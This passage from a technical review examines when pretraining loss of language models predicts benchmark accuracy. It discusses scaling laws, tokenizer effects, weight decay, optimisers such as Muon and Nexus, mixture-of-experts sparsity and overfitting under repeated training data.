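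If $\alpha$ is 0.30, ten times as much compute halves $-\ln Q'$. On a four-option benchmark, successive tenfold increases in compute would then raise a model's accuracy from 25.3% to 29.7%, 43.8%, 62.5%, 78.0% and 88.1%. The first increase adds only 4 points and the third adds 19. A smooth law can therefore produce a curve that looks like a threshold, which is a reason for caution about the sudden start at 2.2. However, the law has not been tested properly near chance, because Krajewski and colleagues left out runs less than 5 points above chance when they fitted it for their forecasts.

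They fitted the law to smaller runs and forecast the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times the compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the forecasts missed by an average of 2.0 percentage points, or 4.7% of the actual accuracy. The relative error ranged from 0.6% on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 9.7% on GSM8K and 13.4% on LBPP, a programming test. The lower figure of about 2%, from their comparison with forecasts made through loss, seems to apply mainly to multiple-choice benchmarks, since the six of those average 1.9%.

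A second version of the law separates the number of parameters $N$ from the number of training tokens $D$:

$$-\ln Q' = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

On held-out runs, which included the largest budgets and the highest ratio of tokens to parameters, it missed by 1.8 points on average. The standard formula for loss has the same shape plus a constant $E$, the lowest possible loss. If both formulas were exact and accuracy depended only on loss, then $-\ln Q'$ would have to be proportional to $L - E$. That gives

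$$Q' = e^{-c(L - E)}$$

for some constant $c$, which has the same exponential form as Gadre's formula. So the two approaches are compatible. But Krajewski and colleagues fit the coefficients separately for each benchmark, and nothing forces them to match those of the loss. Accuracy on one benchmark could depend more on model size, and less on the number of tokens, than loss does. Two models with equal loss would then differ in accuracy on that benchmark.

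These results affect how much weight to give a high correlation between loss and accuracy. Within one recipe, more compute lowers the loss and raises the accuracy. If both follow smooth curves, plotting one against the other must also give a smooth curve, even if changing the loss in some other way would not affect accuracy. Du's finding is stronger evidence because it comes from comparing models that reached the same loss with different sizes and amounts of data, but it does not cover cases where the loss falls because of a new tokenizer or objective.

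A team can predict the accuracy of a larger version of its current model by fitting accuracy to compute, without using loss. That curve cannot help it choose between two settings at the same compute, because it predicts the same accuracy for both. Fitting a separate curve for each setting takes many runs, and the accuracy of small models may be too close to chance. Loss is most useful for choosing between settings, but the scaling evidence is least informative about loss in that case.

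Krajewski and colleagues also trained models on C4 alone, at 44 compute budgets. The law, with new coefficients for each benchmark, fitted the eight on which these models scored more than 10 points above chance. The models stayed at chance level on code and mathematics, since C4 has little of either.

### Each training dataset has its own curve

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, studied the effect of training data more systematically. They trained 528 models, 88 on each of six datasets, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters and the same tokenizer. To check their forecasts, they then trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on each dataset, with about 20 times the compute of the largest earlier runs.

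They found that a shifted power law relates one loss to another:

$$L_1 \approx K\,(L_0 - E_0)^{\kappa} + E_1$$

$E_0$ and $E_1$ are the estimated lowest values of the two losses, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. The law can relate the training losses of two models of the same size that were trained on the same number of tokens but on different data. It can also relate one model's training loss to its loss on a benchmark's correct answers.

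The exponent $\kappa$ determines how the gain on a task changes as training loss falls. For models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, $\kappa$ is 1.08 on HellaSwag and 0.36 on ARC-Easy. According to the fitted curves, the ARC-Easy answer loss falls by 0.17 when training loss drops from 3.0 to 2.9, and by 0.38 when training loss drops from 2.3 to 2.2. On HellaSwag, the same two drops lower the answer loss by about 0.10 and 0.09. A given difference in training loss can therefore mean a larger or smaller difference in answer loss, depending on the task and on how good the models already are.

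Comparing training losses across datasets is much less informative. The table below applies the fitted curves to six models with the same size and number of training tokens, chosen so that the FineWeb-Edu model has a training loss of 2.50.

| Training data | Training loss | Loss on HellaSwag's correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder (code) | 1.16 | 3.42 |
| ProofPile 2 (mathematics) | 1.62 | 3.30 |
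| SmolLM Corpus (educational and synthetic text) | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| SlimPajama (web pages, books and code) | 2.54 | 2.62 |
| FineWeb (general web pages) | 2.71 | 2.52 |

The StarCoder model has the lowest training loss and the highest HellaSwag loss, while the FineWeb model has the highest training loss and the lowest HellaSwag loss. Code is easier to predict than prose because it is more repetitive, and a low loss on code doesn't show that a model can predict what happens next in an everyday scene. Forecasts of this kind missed the HellaSwag loss by about 1.2% on average, or 0.03, so the differences among the last four datasets are too small to be meaningful, but the gap between those four and the code and mathematics datasets is too large to be explained by that error.

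Training loss also had a different relationship with benchmark error for each dataset. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues plotted error against correct-answer loss instead, models from all six datasets fell roughly on one curve for each benchmark. They suggest that training data affects accuracy only through the correct-answer loss, but add that this may not hold at high loss, for example on SciQ and HellaSwag.

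The suggestion is too strong if taken literally. Correct-answer loss leaves out the probabilities of the wrong options, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* needed a separate curve for each dataset. The two findings may differ mainly in precision. A spread of a few points around a common curve looks small when error varies by 40 points across the plot, but it is large for a team choosing between two datasets with similar answer losses. For that team, correct-answer loss is still a better guide than training loss because it is measured on the same text for every model.

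Brandfonbrener and colleagues had less success with formulas that predict error from loss. They reproduced Gadre's good fit for an average of seven tasks, but the curves for some single tasks were systematically wrong. A power law predicts that error keeps growing as loss rises, whereas a real model's error levels off at chance. Adding a fourth parameter for the chance level improved the fit on HellaSwag and MMLU but may have worsened it on other tasks.

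### Why a shared curve does not rank tokenizers

Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested which other choices shift these loss-to-loss curves. They found that training data determines the curve, while model size, optimisation settings, architecture and tokenizer have little effect. The architectures included Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which instead carries a running summary of the text from token to token. They recommend choosing data carefully for its effect on benchmarks, and the architecture and other settings for efficiency.

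One of their comparisons is between a Llama and a Mamba model, each with about 420 million parameters. Both were trained on FineWeb-Edu and had a loss of 2.90 on held-out FineWeb-Edu text. Their average losses on five benchmarks were 4.04 for Llama and 3.88 for Mamba. For models of the same size trained on C4, the averages were 4.78 and 4.75, so changing the data had a much larger effect than changing the architecture. But on ARC-Easy alone, the two FineWeb-Edu models had losses of 5.73 and 5.27 despite their equal validation loss. That gap of 0.46 is large when choosing between two models, even though it looks small on a plot of thousands of checkpoints.

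Models with different tokenizers lie on nearly the same curve, but this doesn't imply that loss can be used to choose a tokenizer. The curve relates one loss to another, and changing the tokenizer can change both losses together while the model stays on the curve.

In this hypothetical example, both axes show loss per token, and tokenizer A has 4 bytes per token while tokenizer B has 5.

| | Validation loss per token | Answer loss per token | Ratio |
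|---|---|---|---|
| Model with tokenizer A | 2.80 | 3.20 | 1.14 |
| Model with tokenizer B, equally good per byte | 3.50 | 4.00 | 1.14 |
| Model with tokenizer B, 5% better per byte | 3.33 | 3.80 | 1.14 |

All three points lie on one straight line because longer tokens raise both losses by the same factor, so a plot would show no effect of the tokenizer. Yet the model with tokenizer A has the lowest loss per token, even though it is no better per byte than the second model and worse than the third.

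Bits per byte would correct for token length, but the vertical axis would still show answer loss instead of accuracy. Answer loss includes the format term, which doesn't affect which option the model picks. Small deviations from the curve could also determine which tokenizer gives the best accuracy, and they are hard to see on a plot that spans whole nats. To test whether loss ranks tokenizers correctly, researchers have to train models with many tokenizers, keeping the data and model size fixed, and compare the order by loss with the order by accuracy.

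### Building validation text that tracks ability

Developers could also try to write better validation text. *SuperValid* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this for 16 benchmarks in six areas: knowledge, basic mathematics, intermediate mathematics, code generation, code completion, and reasoning. A language model first extracts the concepts and reasoning patterns behind the benchmark questions. A search program then looks for related passages in FineWeb, and a second language model discards irrelevant ones. The first model rewrites the rest as new texts with explanations, questions and worked solutions, producing 86,102 texts in total. A model's SuperValid loss for an area is its average loss on that area's texts.

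Sun and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve from this loss to the average benchmark score in each area. Across their experiments, the mean squared error was 0.00151, or a typical error of about 4 points. This error measures how well the curves fit, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast for new models would be.

They also tested how much the rewriting helps. In the knowledge area, the typical error was 2.6 points with the full procedure, 4.8 with the retrieved passages alone, and 8.5 when the validation text was the benchmark questions with their correct answers filled in. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found correct-answer loss more useful than this last result suggests, but in a different setting. They counted only the loss on the answer and used one tokenizer, whereas the filled-in texts also contain the whole question, and the models compared here came from several developers.

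In the test most relevant to model development, Sun and colleagues trained a model on 2 trillion tokens and increased the share of synthetic text halfway through. Ordinary validation loss then jumped relative to the benchmark scores, so the curve relating the two in the first half no longer applied. The SuperValid loss kept nearly the same relationship with the scores. In a comparison of three models with different architectures and data mixtures, it also tracked the scores better than ordinary validation loss did, with or without the token weights from *Capability Salience Vector*.

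Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the validation texts start from the same benchmarks whose scores they are meant to predict. The texts may therefore share the benchmarks' gaps, and a good fit on these 16 benchmarks does not show that the loss tracks ability on others. A Qwen model wrote the texts, and the comparison includes other Qwen models. Models probably predict text from their own family more easily, which would lower the Qwen models' loss without making them more able.

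Sun and colleagues also caution that SuperValid loss is averaged per token and each model uses its own tokenizer, so token length may account for part of the difference in loss between developers' models. They recommend that future work normalise by bytes or characters. The test with the change of data avoids this problem because it follows a single model. That test supports using SuperValid to monitor a training run, but not to choose between tokenizers.

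## Models with similar loss and different accuracy

Models trained with the same objective, tokenizer and data can still differ in network shape, regularisation strength and optimiser (the rule for turning prediction errors into parameter updates). These differences can change accuracy by more or less than the change in loss suggests. The evidence for this is strongest for models trained further after pretraining (the initial training on general text) and for mathematical problems. It is much weaker for zero-shot accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks.

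### Equal predictions from different representations

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran an early controlled test in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They generated training text from three artificial sources: a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token from each), and an existing language model restricted to 2,000 common tokens. They calculated the lowest possible loss for each source as 3.196, 3.758 and 1.865 nats, respectively. They trained masked-token models, which predict a hidden token from the rest of the sentence.

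Liu and colleagues trained models until the loss was close to its minimum, then fine-tuned them (trained them further on a task) or used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of a fixed model. At almost the same loss, larger models' probe accuracy was 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points higher than smaller models' on the three sources. Accuracy also kept rising when training continued after the loss had stopped falling.

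They then varied the training algorithm. One model had an extra training objective designed to harm its later performance without raising its loss. Another was a "lookup table", which represents a sentence internally as just the list of correct probabilities. The probe was tested on recovering parts of a sentence's grammatical structure.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
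|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the harmful goal | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest possible loss and the worst accuracy. The 7-point gaps between the two trained models are well above the standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.5 points. However, the standard deviations seem to come from repeating the probe and not the pretraining.

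Liu and colleagues attribute the differences in accuracy to flatness. A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which sums the curvature of the loss over all the parameters, so a lower trace means a flatter minimum. Each training update is noisy because it uses a random batch of text. The noise persists even at the minimum, because even a perfect model can't predict text with certainty, and it is largest in the directions where the loss curves most. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a simple optimiser with a very small learning rate, this noise gradually moves the parameters towards flatter minima with the same loss.

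Their measurements fit this account. On a third grammar task, the normally trained model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the model with the harmful goal had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. Across model sizes, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as probe accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. A large network can reproduce any smaller one, so its flattest minimum should be at least as flat as the smaller network's. Liu and colleagues also prove that, for a toy language of matching brackets, the flattest solution counts brackets, which is useful for other tasks, while sharper solutions can memorise the answers with random features.

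This result has limited bearing on zero-shot accuracy. Two models with identical output probabilities must choose the same options on a multiple-choice benchmark, even if their internal representations differ. At the exact minimum of the loss, the effect that Liu and colleagues found would therefore appear only when a probe or further training uses the representations, not in a zero-shot test on text like the training text. Models of natural text are not at the minimum, however, and benchmark questions may differ from most of their training text, so two models with equal average loss can still give different answers.

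### Weight decay before and after fine-tuning

Prediction and later learning also diverge in models trained on natural text. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* compares versions of OLMo-2-1B (about 1.5 billion parameters) trained on 140 tokens per parameter with different amounts of weight decay. The accuracies below are averages over HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge before fine-tuning.

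| Weight decay | Validation loss | Accuracy before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 56% |

Before fine-tuning, the models with lower loss had higher accuracy, and the model with a weight decay of 0.1 did best on both measures. The researchers then fine-tuned each of the three models on six sets of worked reasoning problems in mathematics, medicine and other subjects. Afterwards, the model with a weight decay of 0.1 had the lowest accuracy and the one with 0.3 had the highest. The paper plots these accuracies but does not list the values.

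The paper concludes that weight decay does not seem to affect accuracy before fine-tuning. That fits its shorter runs, at 20 tokens per parameter, where average accuracy changed by no more than a point, but not the fall from 61% to 56% in the table. The five benchmarks have about 16,700 test questions in total, so each average has a standard error of roughly half a point. The one-point difference between the first two models could easily be chance, but the five-point difference is too large to be.

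The reversal after fine-tuning is harder to judge, because the paper reports no repeated pretraining runs. The model with a weight decay of 0.1 also came from another study, so it may differ in other ways. The strongest evidence that the reversal is real is that a weight decay of 1.0 gave the best fine-tuned results in all four groups of models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, although the loss was lowest at 0.5 or 0.6 in three of them. The researchers also tried 27 combinations of fine-tuning settings, and higher weight decay still helped, but this is weaker evidence because an unusually good pretraining run would keep its advantage under all of them.

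The paper proposes three mechanisms:

- Linear probes for the sentiment and topic of a text were more accurate on models with higher weight decay, so fine-tuning may start from better organised information.
- Higher weight decay lowered the rank of the matrices that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, roughly halving it at a weight decay of 1.0. This may keep the model from fitting accidental details of its training text.
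- The gap between training and validation loss shrank, which suggests less memorisation.

The paper acknowledges that all three are correlations. The first is close to what Liu and colleagues found, since in both cases the models differ in how easily a simple classifier can use their representations.

### Deep and wide networks

Some papers report mismatches without any fine-tuning. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) compared two 3-billion-parameter networks trained on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 64 wide layers and the other with 256 narrow ones. The wide network had a clearly lower training loss, but it averaged 52.2 on 14 benchmarks, against 52.3 for the deep one. Chen and Wei conclude that training loss doesn't necessarily correlate with benchmark performance, especially in very deep models.

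A difference of 0.1 points shows at most that the two networks were tied. Eight of the 14 benchmarks were zero-shot, and the other six had 5 or 25 worked examples in the prompt. The two networks compare differently when these groups are considered separately.

| | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Lower | Higher |
| Average of 8 zero-shot benchmarks | 50.7 | 50.2 |
| Average of 6 benchmarks with worked examples | 54.1 | 55.1 |

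The network with the lower loss did slightly better zero-shot, scoring higher on six of the eight benchmarks. One of the two exceptions was HumanEval, a programming test, where the difference of 1.2 points amounts to two problems out of 164. The deep network's clearer advantages were on CommonsenseQA (55.7 against 52.9), the Chinese exams in C-Eval (61.4 against 57.8) and the word problems in GSM8K (38.1 against 35.3). Of these three, only CommonsenseQA was zero-shot.

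The deep network also had a peak learning rate of 0.006, twice that of the wide one. When Chen and Wei trained the deep network at 0.003, its average was 49.4. Changing the learning rate therefore mattered far more than the difference in shape, and the tie depends on the deep network's higher rate. Chen and Wei report no repeated runs.

Their second example is Keel, their own design for very deep networks. Keel changes where the network rescales its signals and gives more weight to the connections that bypass each layer. At a peak learning rate of 0.0015, Keel had a slightly higher training loss than the standard deep network but a higher average score, 50.5 against 49.5. On the zero-shot benchmarks, Keel averaged 49.0 against 48.4, and all of that gain came from CommonsenseQA. Most of the remaining gain came from MMLU and two sets of Chinese exams. Evaluation programs usually score these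 benchmarks by option letter, so part of Keel's gain may come from being better at using the letters, which would raise its scores but be weak evidence of how much it knows.

*M3Former* (2026) also changed the connections between layers, with a more ordinary result. Its new way of mixing information across layers lowered the loss of two models by 0.010 and 0.008. Average zero-shot accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.3 points in these two models and two others, and the new design beat the standard one in 30 of 40 comparisons, each on a single task. The largest gains, 2.5 to 3.7 points, were on LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage. A lower loss should help most there, because the task is very close to the training objective. With five worked examples, one of the four models did 0.3 points worse than the standard design.

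### Optimisers

Small differences in loss are hard to test against accuracy. In *Muon Meets Mamba*, Battalov, Kramin and colleagues (2026) trained a 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 model with AdamW, the usual optimiser, and with Muon, which adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole. The two runs differed in loss by 0.017, but the lower loss brought no gain in zero-shot accuracy. The averages were 41.7% and 42.0%, and most of the differences were within noise. At the rate assumed earlier, 20 points of accuracy per nat, this gap would correspond to a gain of only 0.3 points. The experiment could hardly have detected so small a gain, so it is not good evidence that the loss was misleading.

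*Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger mismatch. The method, also called Nexus, adds to an existing optimiser. A normal optimiser adds up the updates calculated from several small batches of text and applies the total. Nexus takes a small step after each batch on a temporary copy of the model, so each update is calculated after the previous one has taken effect. It then passes the total change in the copy's parameters to the main optimiser. This favours parameters at which different kinds of text produce similar updates.

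The reasoning behind it starts from an expression for a model's loss on a new task:

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^2 s$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the trained parameters, $\theta^*$ for the nearest parameters that minimise the task's loss, $d$ for the distance between them, and $s$ for the curvature of the task's loss along the line joining them. Flatness reduces $s$, whereas Nexus is designed to reduce $d$. Chen and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that of two models with the same average training loss, the one whose data sources have minima closer together has the lower expected loss on a new task. The proof assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training sources. The predicted advantage is inversely proportional to the number of sources, so it could be small when the training text has many sources.

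Chen and colleagues tested the method at several strengths on a 3-billion-parameter model, with AdamW as the main optimiser. The accuracies are averages over eight benchmarks.

| Optimiser | Validation loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW alone | 1.606 | 37.1% |
| Nexus, strength 0.01 | 1.598 | 38.2% |
| Nexus, strength 0.04 | 1.600 | 39.5% |
| Nexus, strength 0.10 | 1.602 | 40.2% |
| Nexus, strength 0.40 | 1.622 | 37.7% |

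A team choosing by loss would pick a strength of 0.01 and give up 2 points of accuracy, though it would correctly reject the highest strength. The first four losses are so close that they are best treated as tied, in which case the team could not use loss to identify the more accurate model. Muon lowered the loss by 0.029 and raised average accuracy by 2.3 points. A team choosing by loss would also pick Muon over Nexus at 0.10, even though Nexus gained slightly more accuracy.

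Most of the average gain came from two mathematics benchmarks. Nexus raised accuracy on GSM8K from 44% to 59% and on MATH from 32% to 40%. Accuracy rose by 4 points on HumanEval and about 1 point on MMLU, but fell by 3 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Chen and colleagues describe no fine-tuning step, so the differences seem to be present after pretraining alone. However, the mathematics benchmarks require models to write out their answers, whereas teams usually measure zero-shot accuracy on multiple-choice tests.

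The GSM8K gain is surprisingly large even given the small drop in loss on GSM8K's own answers, which was only 0.032. With AdamW alone, moving from a 1-billion to a 3-billion-parameter model lowered that loss by 0.170 and raised accuracy by 26 points. At that rate, a drop of 0.032 would raise accuracy by about 5 points. In the smaller model, Nexus lowered the loss on GSM8K's answers by almost the same amount, 0.033, and accuracy rose by only 2 points.

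The choice of test questions probably doesn't explain the 15-point difference. The Nexus model still solved more than 95% of the GSM8K problems that the AdamW model had solved, so it lost at most about 2 points and gained about 17. Random variation between training runs is a more serious concern, because the main comparison has only one model for each optimiser and size. The training data is also private, which makes the result harder to check. The result is a strong reason to test optimisers on mathematics directly, but until someone repeats the comparison with several seeds, it is a poor basis for estimating how large the effect usually is.

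### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces one block in each layer with many parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Adding experts increases the total number of parameters while barely changing the computation per token. The model is sparser when each token uses a smaller share of the experts.

*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) trained many mixture-of-experts models on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematical. The models varied in width, in the number of experts per layer (8 to 256) and in the number of experts each token used (2 to 16). Training and validation loss both fell steadily as the number of experts increased. Accuracy on HellaSwag and TriviaQA rose with every fall in loss, and sparsity made little difference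 to that relationship.

On GSM8K, accuracy rose at first and then fell, even though the loss kept improving. It peaked at about 20 training tokens per parameter, counting the parameters of all the experts, which is roughly 6 billion parameters for a model trained on 125 billion tokens. More sparsity still helped on mathematics when models used little computation per token, but denser designs did better when they used more. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token were better at mathematics.

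Nakamura and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reasoning may need more computation per token, which extra experts don't provide if each token uses the same number of them. Spreading a fixed amount of text over more experts also gives each one less to learn from. That may do little harm to storing facts, which benefits from extra parameters, but it could prevent the experts from learning a general procedure.

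A longer run also shows that these abilities can respond differently to training. Nakamura and colleagues trained a model with 16 experts per layer on 1 trillion tokens, most of them general web text, and compared it with a model of the same design trained on the original 125 billion tokens.

| Training tokens | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 billion | 27.9% | 42.6% | 31.8% |
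| 1 trillion | 53.5% | 53.8% | 36.3% |

The gain on TriviaQA was more than five times the gain on GSM8K. The longer run also used a different mixture of text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training length.

The main tests included four worked examples in the prompt, but the decline on GSM8K also appeared zero-shot. In the zero-shot test, each model wrote 128 solutions to every problem, and its most common answer counted. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K's training problems raised accuracy overall but didn't remove the decline. Here, the mismatch between loss and accuracy existed before fine-tuning and remained after it, whereas in the weight-decay models it appeared only after fine-tuning.

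In a separate set of models trained mainly on Python code, zero-shot accuracy on HumanEval also fell as the sparse models became sparser. This evidence is weaker because those models trained on the code four times, so memorisation could have lowered their training loss.

Nakamura and colleagues report no repeated runs. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so an accuracy near 30% has a standard error of about 1.3 points from the choice of questions alone, and a small drop between two neighbouring models is weak evidence of a real difference. The overall pattern is more convincing because it appears at several model sizes, on a harder variant of GSM8K and in networks with twice as many layers. It also remained after the researchers removed GSM8K's training problems and synthetic problems based on them from the training text.

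*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds no such reversal. Its mixture-of-experts models use up to 1 billion parameters per token, and their loss on benchmark tasks loosely followed validation loss. But their accuracy stayed near chance on every task except HellaSwag, where Nakamura and colleagues also found that accuracy follows loss. The models were therefore too weak to show whether sparsity harms reasoning accuracy.

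In Nakamura's experiments, the loss on GSM8K's reference solutions also began to rise as models became too sparse, while average validation loss kept falling. A team deciding how many experts to use could therefore detect the problem from the loss on reference solutions, without relying on noisy accuracy scores.

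## Training repeatedly on a small dataset

Developers who run short of text train on the same documents many times. Training loss then partly reflects memorisation, so they have to rely on validation loss. But repetition can make validation loss rise while benchmark accuracy is still improving.

### Why validation loss turns upward

From the second pass on, updates reinforce anything that makes the exact training tokens more probable, including accidental details that will not recur in new text. On new text, those details can make the model confident in a wrong continuation, which log loss penalises heavily. If the probability of the correct token drops from 0.05 to 0.005, the loss on that token rises by 2.3 nats. Raising another correct token's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 saves only 0.18 nats, so it takes about 13 such improvements to offset one such drop. Validation loss can therefore rise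 even while predictions improve at most positions.

Larger models usually reach this point sooner. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of several sizes on the same billion tokens of web text, without weight decay or dropout. Validation loss was lowest after about 15 passes for a model with 127 million parameters, but after about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of unique text grew in proportion to model size, the best number of passes hardly changed. The kind of text also mattered. After 16 passes over a smaller dataset, the loss of a model trained on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while the loss of one trained on books had not risen.

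Part of the rise in validation loss is specific to each training run. Yang and colleagues found that averaging the raw scores of independently trained models lowered the loss and reduced its later rise. The models share the errors that come from their common dataset, but their other errors differ and partly cancel in the average.

A model can generalise poorly even when the gap between its losses on seen and unseen text is small. When Chai and Xiong repeated each portion of the data several times in a row, instead of returning to it once per pass, the gap nearly vanished, but the loss on unseen text rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

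### Accuracy that improves after validation loss turns

In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a next-token model with 1 billion parameters for 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens. Its benchmark performance kept improving after its validation loss had stopped falling and begun to rise.

The main experiments used HellaSwag and MMLU, both scored by answer text with a correction for length. HellaSwag provides the better evidence. It was fully zero-shot, whereas the MMLU score combined prompts with zero to five worked examples. Chance is 25% on both benchmarks, and next-token models trained on 1 billion unique tokens reached 41% on HellaSwag but only 29% on MMLU.

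Ni and colleagues tracked the loss on the right options and the average loss on the wrong ones during the 64-pass run. The right options already had a clearly lower loss at the first checkpoint, after 3,600 updates. Once the model began to overfit, the loss rose on both, but more on the wrong options, so the gap kept widening. The pattern appeared with both in-domain and out-of-domain training data.

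Their explanation is that repetition makes the model overconfident about some stretches of text. This greatly increases the loss where the model is wrong, but it can leave the ranking of the answer options unchanged, so the model gives the same answer. They suggest that answers the model writes itself are similarly robust, because overconfidence about inessential tokens may do little harm. Consistent with this, a next-token model they trained for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python overfitted early, as measured by validation loss, before its scores on programming benchmarks declined.

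The widening gap is weaker evidence of learning than the rise in accuracy. Suppose a model has a loss of 20 nats on the right option and 22 on a wrong one. If overconfidence raises both by 20%, they become 24 and 26.4. The gap grows from 2 to 2.4 nats, but the model's answer stays the same. Averaging the loss over the wrong options also hides the loss on the most likely one.

Ni and colleagues report another mismatch in models trained for 96 passes over 1 billion tokens of low-, medium- or high-quality web text. Benchmark performance improved with data quality, but the model trained on medium-quality text had the lowest validation loss. They attribute this to overconfidence too. Another possible cause is that the validation text came from C4, which may resemble the medium-quality data most closely. Lourie and colleagues found that changing the validation text can reverse a comparison between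 datasets.

Loss and accuracy did agree when the researchers enlarged the next-token model from 1 to 8 billion parameters without adding data. The larger models overfitted more and did worse on the benchmarks.

### Whether accuracy falls later

Accuracy did fall in a longer run. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter next-token model for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. Validation loss began to rise after about 10,000 updates, around pass 28. Accuracy on HellaSwag and PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, began to fall after about 30,000 updates, around pass 84, so stopping at the lowest validation loss would have ended training about 56 passes before accuracy started to fall.

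The two studies probably observed the same delayed decline over different lengths of training. Ni's run ended at pass 64, before the pass at which accuracy began to fall in Gao's. Ni and colleagues also say that performance usually starts to fall long after validation loss starts to rise, and cite training for 192 passes over 0.5 billion tokens as an example.

The match is only approximate. Ni's model had 1.5 unique tokens per parameter and Gao's had 5, so Ni's should overfit sooner. Ni and colleagues also lowered the learning rate late in training, which usually improves a model, while Gao and colleagues kept it constant after warm-up. Extending Ni's run to 128 or 192 passes over the same 1.5 billion tokens would be a direct test.

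The delay between rising validation loss and falling accuracy varies with the kind of training. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) continued training existing models on a limited set of mathematical text for up to 180 passes. Accuracy began to fall with no clear delay after validation loss began to rise. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned models on long worked solutions and found that accuracy kept improving with more passes, even as validation loss rose substantially. The models also became more likely to finish their reasoning, which is essential for giving an answer but involves few of the tokens in the average loss.

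Stopping the rise in validation loss does not necessarily improve accuracy either. Gao and colleagues found that a dropout rate of 0.1 in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, prevented the rise but did not significantly improve benchmark results. The same rate in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, lowered the loss and raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 46.8% to 51.3%. Increasing weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the average to 50.0%. A lower loss at the end of a long run can therefore reflect either better learning or only less overconfidence.

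### Comparing recipes by their lowest loss

Loss has predicted benchmark accuracy more reliably when researchers tuned each recipe against overfitting before comparing them. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for the best way to train on 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. They tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes for each model size. The best settings used 8 or 16 passes, and the largest models needed a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. They also tested ensembles, which average the raw scores of several models, and single models trained partly on text that an ensemble had generated.

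They selected the best recipes by validation loss and ran no benchmarks until the end of the project. When they did, models with lower loss also had lower average error on PIQA, SciQ and ARC-Easy. The best ensemble outperformed the best model without tuned regularisation by over 9% on average. The agreement between loss and benchmark error is good evidence for loss as a proxy, because the benchmark results could not influence the choice of recipe.

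However, the differences in loss were large. The best regularised 300-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.57, and an ensemble of eight models of that size had 3.32. Ranking models correctly across a gap of 0.25 nats is weak evidence that loss can rank recipes 0.02 nats apart.

Kim and colleagues also found that the loss of a single model was a poor guide to building large ensembles. The best ensembles generally used members trained for twice as many passes as the best single model, with half the weight decay, so each member was more overfitted. A team that plans to use an ensemble should therefore compare losses for whole ensembles.

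*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* covers more runs, with models of 14 to 600 million parameters. Some runs made up to 64 passes over the same text, and others added up to 16 paraphrases of each document. The researchers tuned the learning rate and weight decay by validation loss. Accuracy followed the same curve against validation bits per byte in all the runs, both on average across LAMBADA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, RACE and SQuAD and on each of the five tasks. Models of this size score near chance on harder benchmarks such as GSM8K, so for those the researchers measured the loss on reference answers instead of accuracy, and they found the same pattern.

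The paper's conclusion that validation loss predicts ability regardless of the training setting is too broad. The single curve is good evidence about regularised runs, but not about the overfitted runs in which Ni and Gao found mismatches. The plots cover a 40-fold range of model sizes, so small differences between recipes at one size would be hard to see. Tuned weight decay probably also kept most runs from overfitting badly. The paper's formula counts each repeated token as worth between zero and one fresh token, so it cannot describe a model that ends up worse than after one pass. Chai and Xiong, who used no weight decay, found that about a quarter of their repeated runs with a suitable comparison did end up worse.

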